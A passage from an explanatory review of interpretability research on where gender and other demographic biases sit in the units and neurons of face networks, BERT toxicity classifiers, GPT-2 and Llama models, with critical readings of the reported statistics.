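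Many weak, independent units would produce this kind of decline. If every unit had the average effect and varied independently, all 512 would give about 94%, 256 would give 86%, 64 would give 71% and 16 would give 61%. The measured 91.1% is close to the 94% expected for all 512, so the units seem to add to each other's information about gender more than they repeat it. Correlations between units were also low, with absolute values below 0.17 for 95% of pairs.

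The same units carry other attributes very differently:

| Attribute | Units with a significant effect | Average share of a unit's variance | All 512 units | Random groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 100% | 69.1% | AUC near 1.0 | AUC 0.95 with 16 units, 0.72 with 2 |
| Gender | 71.5% | 0.45% | 91.1% correct | steady decline |
| Viewpoint | 54.7% | 0.20% | average error 7.35° | chance with 32 units |

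For identity, the AUC is the probability that two images of one person have more similar unit values than two images of different people. It isn't directly comparable with the accuracy for gender or the error in degrees for viewpoint. Still, the share of variance an attribute explains is a much better predictor of how many units its task needs than the number of units it significantly affects. Identity significantly affects only 1.4 times as many units as gender, but explains about 150 times as much of a typical unit's variance.

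This network was trained on 5.7 million images to tell 58,020 people apart, a task in which gender is a legitimate clue rather than a shortcut. A blond-hair classifier trained on CelebA, where gender is a shortcut, might concentrate gender in fewer units, so the 71.5% is not an estimate of how many units a gender shortcut occupies.

Identity, gender and viewpoint were more clearly separated in mixtures of units than in single units. Parde and colleagues used principal component analysis to replace the 512 units with 512 mixtures, ordered by how much of the layer's variation each captures. Identity was strongest in roughly the first 150 mixtures, gender mainly in the next 50 and viewpoint in the later ones. Each original unit contributed about equally to all three ranges.

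### Identity words in toxicity classifiers

Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, looked for identity words in classifiers that rely on them as a shortcut. They took BERT models that others had trained to detect toxic comments, froze them, and replaced the classification head with a sparse one. The new head has the same two weight penalties as the probes of Dalvi and colleagues. They fitted heads with progressively weaker penalties and chose the sparsest one whose accuracy was within 5% of the best on held-out comments. For toxicity, fewer than ten penultimate units per class were enough.

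They then kept only the five units with the largest weights in each head. The test sets contain equal numbers of toxic and harmless comments, so chance is 50%:

| Type of comment | Original head, all units | Original head, top 5 | Sparse head, all its units | Sparse head, top 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 83.33% | 55.35% | 82.47% | 82.33% |
| Insult | 72.72% | 50.00% | 77.14% | 75.80% |
| Identity hate | 79.85% | 57.87% | 74.93% | 71.49% |
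| Severely toxic | 71.53% | 50.00% | 67.57% | 50.00% |

Five units therefore contain nearly all the information needed to recognise toxic comments in general. The other units may contain it too. The sparse head fell to 50.00% without its top five units, but it uses only a few others. Wong and colleagues did not fit a head to five random units, which might also do well if the layer is redundant.

The failure of the original head's top five units is also weaker evidence than it seems. An accuracy of exactly 50.00% on a balanced test suggests that the head gave every comment the same answer, perhaps only because its decision threshold was no longer suitable. Refitting the head on those five units would show how much information they contain.

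In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the original head performed better. Its accuracy was 74.03% with all units, 58.46% with only the top ten for each class, and 55.22% with only the others. Either group alone was enough for most of the full accuracy, as expected if the units carry redundant information.

To find out what the units respond to, the researchers used LIME, which fits a simple model of how each word in a sentence affects a chosen output, here a unit's value. They averaged each word's effect over all the comments that contain it and displayed the 30 strongest words for each unit as a word cloud. Among the top units that the sparse head uses as evidence of toxicity, 27% of the words referred to nationalities, religions, sexual identities and similar groups, compared with 7.5% among the original head's top ten units.

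These percentages are shares of words, not of units, so they don't show how many units respond to identity words. If five clouds held 30 words each, 27% would be about 40 words, which could fill little more than one cloud or be spread evenly over all five.

The comparison shows that inspecting only a network's top-weighted units can miss a shortcut. Both heads take input from the same layer, and the classifier with its original head is known to be biased against identity groups. A search among the ten largest weights would have found little of the shortcut, so the bias must reach the output through many smaller weights, or through units whose strongest words are not gender or identity words.

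### What remained after debiasing

Wong and colleagues also tested a BERT classifier that its developers had trained to avoid this bias. Identity words had largely disappeared from the units that count towards toxicity, but they made up 43% of the words for the units that count against it. The classifier seems to have learned the reverse shortcut, that comments mentioning these groups are harmless.

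The researchers checked this by adding the word "christianity" to the end of toxic comments that the sparse head had classified correctly. The sparse head then classified 74.4% of them as not toxic. The original head classified 62.2% of the same comments with the added word as not toxic, although the bias was again hard to see in its top units.

Both percentages are hard to interpret without a baseline. The three examples in the paper had toxicity scores of 0.51 or 0.52 before the change and 0.45 to 0.49 afterwards, so a small shift was enough to cross the cut-off of 0.5. Adding an unrelated word such as "furniture" might also change some answers. The researchers selected the comments by the sparse head's answers, so the original head may have misclassified some of them before any word was added. Still, the word clouds and the direction of the shifts both indicate that identity words now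 count as evidence of harmlessness.

### Which neurons turn "he" into "she"?

A generative model has no class for gender, so researchers measure the effect on the words it predicts. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, studied GPT-2 with 2,873 sentence openings about professions, such as "The nurse said that". Their measure for this example is

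y = probability of "he" / probability of "she"

GPT-2 gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, so y, the ratio of the two, was 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised y to 13.1. The total effect is the relative change, 13.1 / 0.14 − 1, or about 93.

To measure how much of this effect passes through certain neurons, they left "nurse" in the sentence but gave those neurons the values they would have had for "man". All other neurons responded as usual. This method is called causal mediation analysis because it treats the neurons as mediators, or intermediate steps, between the input and the output. Unlike zeroing, it sets the chosen neurons to values that occur naturally for another word.

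In the smallest standard GPT-2, changing together the 4% of neurons with the strongest individual effects was enough to match the total effect. Of these neurons, 57% came from the word embeddings (the values that represent each word on entry) and the first layer after them. Neurons here are coordinates of the main information channel. Each of the 13 layers, including the embeddings, has 768, so 4% is about 400 of 9,984.

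The 4% is less sparse than it sounds. Replacing all 768 embedding values of "nurse" with those of "man" has the full effect, because it is the same as changing the word itself, and it involves only 7.7% of the neurons. The 4% should therefore be compared with 7.7% rather than with 100%, which makes it about half the number of neurons needed to replace the word completely.

The effects of single neurons added up to only 4.0, while changing all neurons at once had an effect of 112.3. Vig and colleagues conclude that neurons strengthen each other's effects, but using a ratio could produce much of this difference by itself. For example, if ten neurons each double y, each has an effect of 1 and the sum is 10, but together they multiply y by 1,024, for an effect of 1,023.

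For GPT-2, an effect of 112.3 means that y becomes 113.3 times as large, and the natural logarithm of 113.3 is 4.7. If thousands of neurons each contributed a tiny part of this logarithm, their separate effects would add up to about 4.7, not far from the measured 4.0. This calculation is rough because it treats the average over all sentences as a single sentence and ignores that later layers depend on earlier ones. But it shows that neurons don't have to interact in any special way to produce the large gap between 112.3 and 4.0.

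The experiment also covers more than stereotypes, because "man" is male by definition. The selected neurons may represent explicit gender or other differences between "man" and a profession. An untrained GPT-2 had an average effect of only 0.12, so the trained model learned the association. The effect was spread much more evenly across the layers when "they" was used as a neutral pronoun. BERT and other models that fill in missing words also lacked GPT-2's concentration in the first layers, so the 4% may not apply to them.

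### Gender neurons and general neurons

In *Understanding and Mitigating Gender Bias in LLMs via Interpretable Neuron Editing*, Yu and Ananiadou (2025) traced individual neurons in Llama-7B, a larger generative model. They started by looking for neurons that influence whether "woman" or "man" follows "The nurse is a" and "The guard is a". In their analysis, a neuron multiplies a fixed pattern by its current value and adds the result to the main information channel, so a negative value reverses the pattern's effect.

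They call a neuron a "gender neuron" if its pattern raises words for one gender and lowers words for the other. These are four of them:

| Location | Words raised by a positive value | Value for "guard" | Value for "nurse" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 11 | female | −0.04 | 0.15 |
| Layer 14 | male | 0.18 | −0.06 |
| Layer 18 (attention) | male | 0.38 | −0.41 |
| Layer 20 | female | −0.03 | 1.09 |

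All four push towards "man" after "guard" and towards "woman" after "nurse", so zeroing one of them would weaken both stereotypes. Zeroing a neuron that always raised "man" could make some answers more stereotyped, because that neuron would counteract the stereotype about nurses while reinforcing the one about guards.

Yu and Ananiadou also found "general neurons", which respond to the marker at the start of every text and have unusually large values. These neurons lie in the first layers and rank among the ten most important for gender across 1,000 sentences. Zeroing just two of them cut accuracy from 63.5% to 31.5% on reading comprehension and from 51.9% to 7.5% on arithmetic. Like the outlier units that Kovaleva and colleagues disabled in BERT, they affect almost everything the model does. Ranking neurons only by their influence on gendered words would therefore mislabel them as carriers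 of gender.

To avoid such neurons, the researchers collected 150 candidates and excluded those that act mainly at the start marker. They then masked each remaining candidate to measure its influence on gendered words and arithmetic, and chose 50 to edit. These 50 are about 0.01% of the 483,328 neurons they considered.

The table compares this selection with two simpler selections of 50 neurons each, and with fine-tuning on sentences that reverse the stereotypes. A higher StereoSet score means the model's output favors nonsense and stereotypes less. A lower WinoGender score means the model's output varies less between paired sentences that differ in gender.

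| Llama-7B | StereoSet | WinoGender | Reading | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.5 | 0.95 | 63.5% | 51.9% |
| 50 neurons, selected as above | 61.6 | 0.81 | 63.5% | 52.0% |
| 50 neurons that directly favour the predicted word | 59.1 | 0.95 | 63.5% | 52.0% |
| 50 neurons with the largest values | 62.8 | 1.16 | 31.5% | 7.2% |
| Fine-tuning | 65.3 | 0.63 | 55.5% | 54.2% |

The choice of neurons matters, since one group of 50 had almost no effect and another ruined the model. The best selection left general ability intact but removed only 15% of the WinoGender difference, and 9% in Vicuna, a related model. Most of the bias in these models therefore remains after the 50 neurons are removed, either because other neurons also carry it or because the selection missed important ones.

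Fairness scores alone can also be misleading, because a model that can no longer process sentences correctly is likely to favor neither "he" nor "she". In Vicuna, editing the neurons with the largest values reduced the WinoGender difference from 1.16 to 0.13, but accuracy on a set of science questions fell from 73.2% to 22.8%.

### Neurons that respond to changed demographic words

A study from July 2026 selected neurons by how they respond to demographic words, without asking which answer they favour. Martra, Martínez Cámara and Ureña López (2026), in *Fairness Pruning*, used three generative models with one to three billion parameters. They wrote pairs of prompts that differ in one word, such as a Christian or a Muslim applying for a job, and measured the neurons inside each MLP layer. A neuron's score is

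score = average over pairs of |average activation on prompt 1 − average activation on prompt 2|

The score uses the absolute value of each difference, so it ignores the direction. If neuron A is 0.5 higher for "Muslim" in both of two pairs, and neuron B is 0.5 higher in one pair and 0.5 lower in the other, both score 0.5, although only A responds consistently to the word. Like other scores based on uncorrected activation differences, this one also favours neurons with large values. If activations are generally larger in the last layer, this might explain why the average score was highest there for every model, language and demographic category.

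Gender produced the weakest response of the five categories, 3 to 11 times weaker than the strongest, depending on the model. Martra and colleagues argue that each category has largely separate neurons, because the top 1% of neurons for two categories had an overlap of only 0.20 to 0.32 in the Llama models. But on this measure, which Fan and colleagues also used, an overlap of 0.20 to 0.32 means that two lists of equal length share about a third to a half of their neurons, compared with 1% by chance. Many of these shared neurons may respond to any change of word, which could be tested with pairs that differ in a neutral word.

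The researchers then zeroed the highest-scoring neurons and tested the models on BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about people from different groups. In the ambiguous questions, the text doesn't contain the answer, so the right choice is "unknown". In the others, it does. A positive bias score means that errors tend to follow stereotypes. These are the changes in Llama-3.2-1B, in percentage points, from starting scores of 1.70% and 1.75%:

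| Neurons zeroed | Ambiguous questions | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Religion, top 1 | +0.12 | −0.07 |
| Religion, top 5 | +0.45 | +0.17 |
| Religion, top 40 | −0.07 | +0.19 |
| Age, top 5 | +0.19 | −0.16 |
| Age, top 10 | −0.22 | +0.34 |
| Age, top 20 | −0.35 | +0.09 |
| Race, top 5 | +0.27 | +0.30 |
| Race, top 20 | −0.11 | +0.26 |

The top neuron for religion scored 32% higher than the second, yet removing it changed overall bias by only about a tenth of a point. Removing larger sets of neurons didn't steadily reduce bias, and in some cases increased it.

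Effects were larger on the questions about religion. In Llama-3.2-3B, zeroing five religion neurons raised the bias on ambiguous questions from 6.00% to 6.67%, while zeroing 20 lowered it to 1.50%. On unambiguous questions, zeroing the 20 neurons changed the bias from 3.84% to −1.67%, so errors now tended to go against the stereotype.

Even these changes may be partly noise. The scores for ambiguous religion questions are all multiples of one six-hundredth, which is consistent with 600 questions. If the model rarely answers "unknown", each score has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. Comparing the same questions before and after zeroing neurons reduces the uncertainty, but the paper gives no confidence intervals. In the Spanish tests of Salamandra-2B, zeroing neurons selected for age also shifted the religion score by up to 5 points, so the effects were either not specific to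 religion or not reliable.

With sets of 5 or 20 neurons removed, Llama-3.2-1B kept an average of 99.49% of its original performance on five language and knowledge tests. This average covers four sets, and the researchers didn't run these tests with the set of 40 neurons removed. They see the result as proof that the model processes demographic words and general knowledge in separate circuits. However, 20 neurons are 0.015% of the 131,072 in these layers, and removing 20 random ones might do just as little damage, which none of their experiments checks.

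### Do these neurons regulate bias?

Martra and colleagues conclude that the neurons regulate how the model expresses bias and do not store it. They argue that if the top neuron stored a stereotype, removing that neuron should change the answers substantially. They also expected that removing stored bias would lower both scores, but the scores moved in opposite directions in six of the eight experiments.

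Redundancy explains the small effect of the top neuron equally well, since many other neurons could carry the same association. The researchers describe the neurons as part of a redundant system.

Changes of sign can also occur without regulation, because the score ignores direction. Suppose the four highest-ranked neurons each only store an association, and contribute −4, +3, +3 and −2 to a model's bias. Removing the first raises the bias by 4, removing the first two raises it by 1, removing the first three lowers it by 2, and removing all four leaves it unchanged. If each direction were a coin toss, the two scores would move in opposite directions in at least six out of eight cases 14% of the time.

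Evidence for regulation would have to show that a neuron changes how other neurons respond to a demographic word. Yu and Ananiadou measured this kind of effect for arithmetic. When they masked the two general neurons, a later neuron that favours the answer "eight" fell from 3.79 to 0.48 on the problem 3 + 5, and two others changed sign. Martra and colleagues don't report measuring this for bias, so their results don't favour regulation over redundancy.

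Results are more consistent when neurons are chosen by the direction of their effect. Voria, Openja and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Stereotypes in Pre-trained Transformers*, collected 1,018 stereotypes, such as the idea that young people lack a work ethic, and generated ten sentences for each with the group left out. They used Integrated Gradients to find the neurons in BERT that most increase the probability of the stereotyped group, and kept those that ranked highly across different sentences. Suppressing these neurons substantially reduced stereotyped answers but had little effect on BERT's performance on tasks such as classifying rude comments.

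Martra and colleagues report that this method found one to three neurons per stereotype. These counts don't give a total for gender bias, because the 102 gender stereotypes in the collection could share a few neurons or each have their own. The method also requires a neuron to rank highly across several sentences, which shortens the lists and may leave out neurons that contribute weakly to every sentence.
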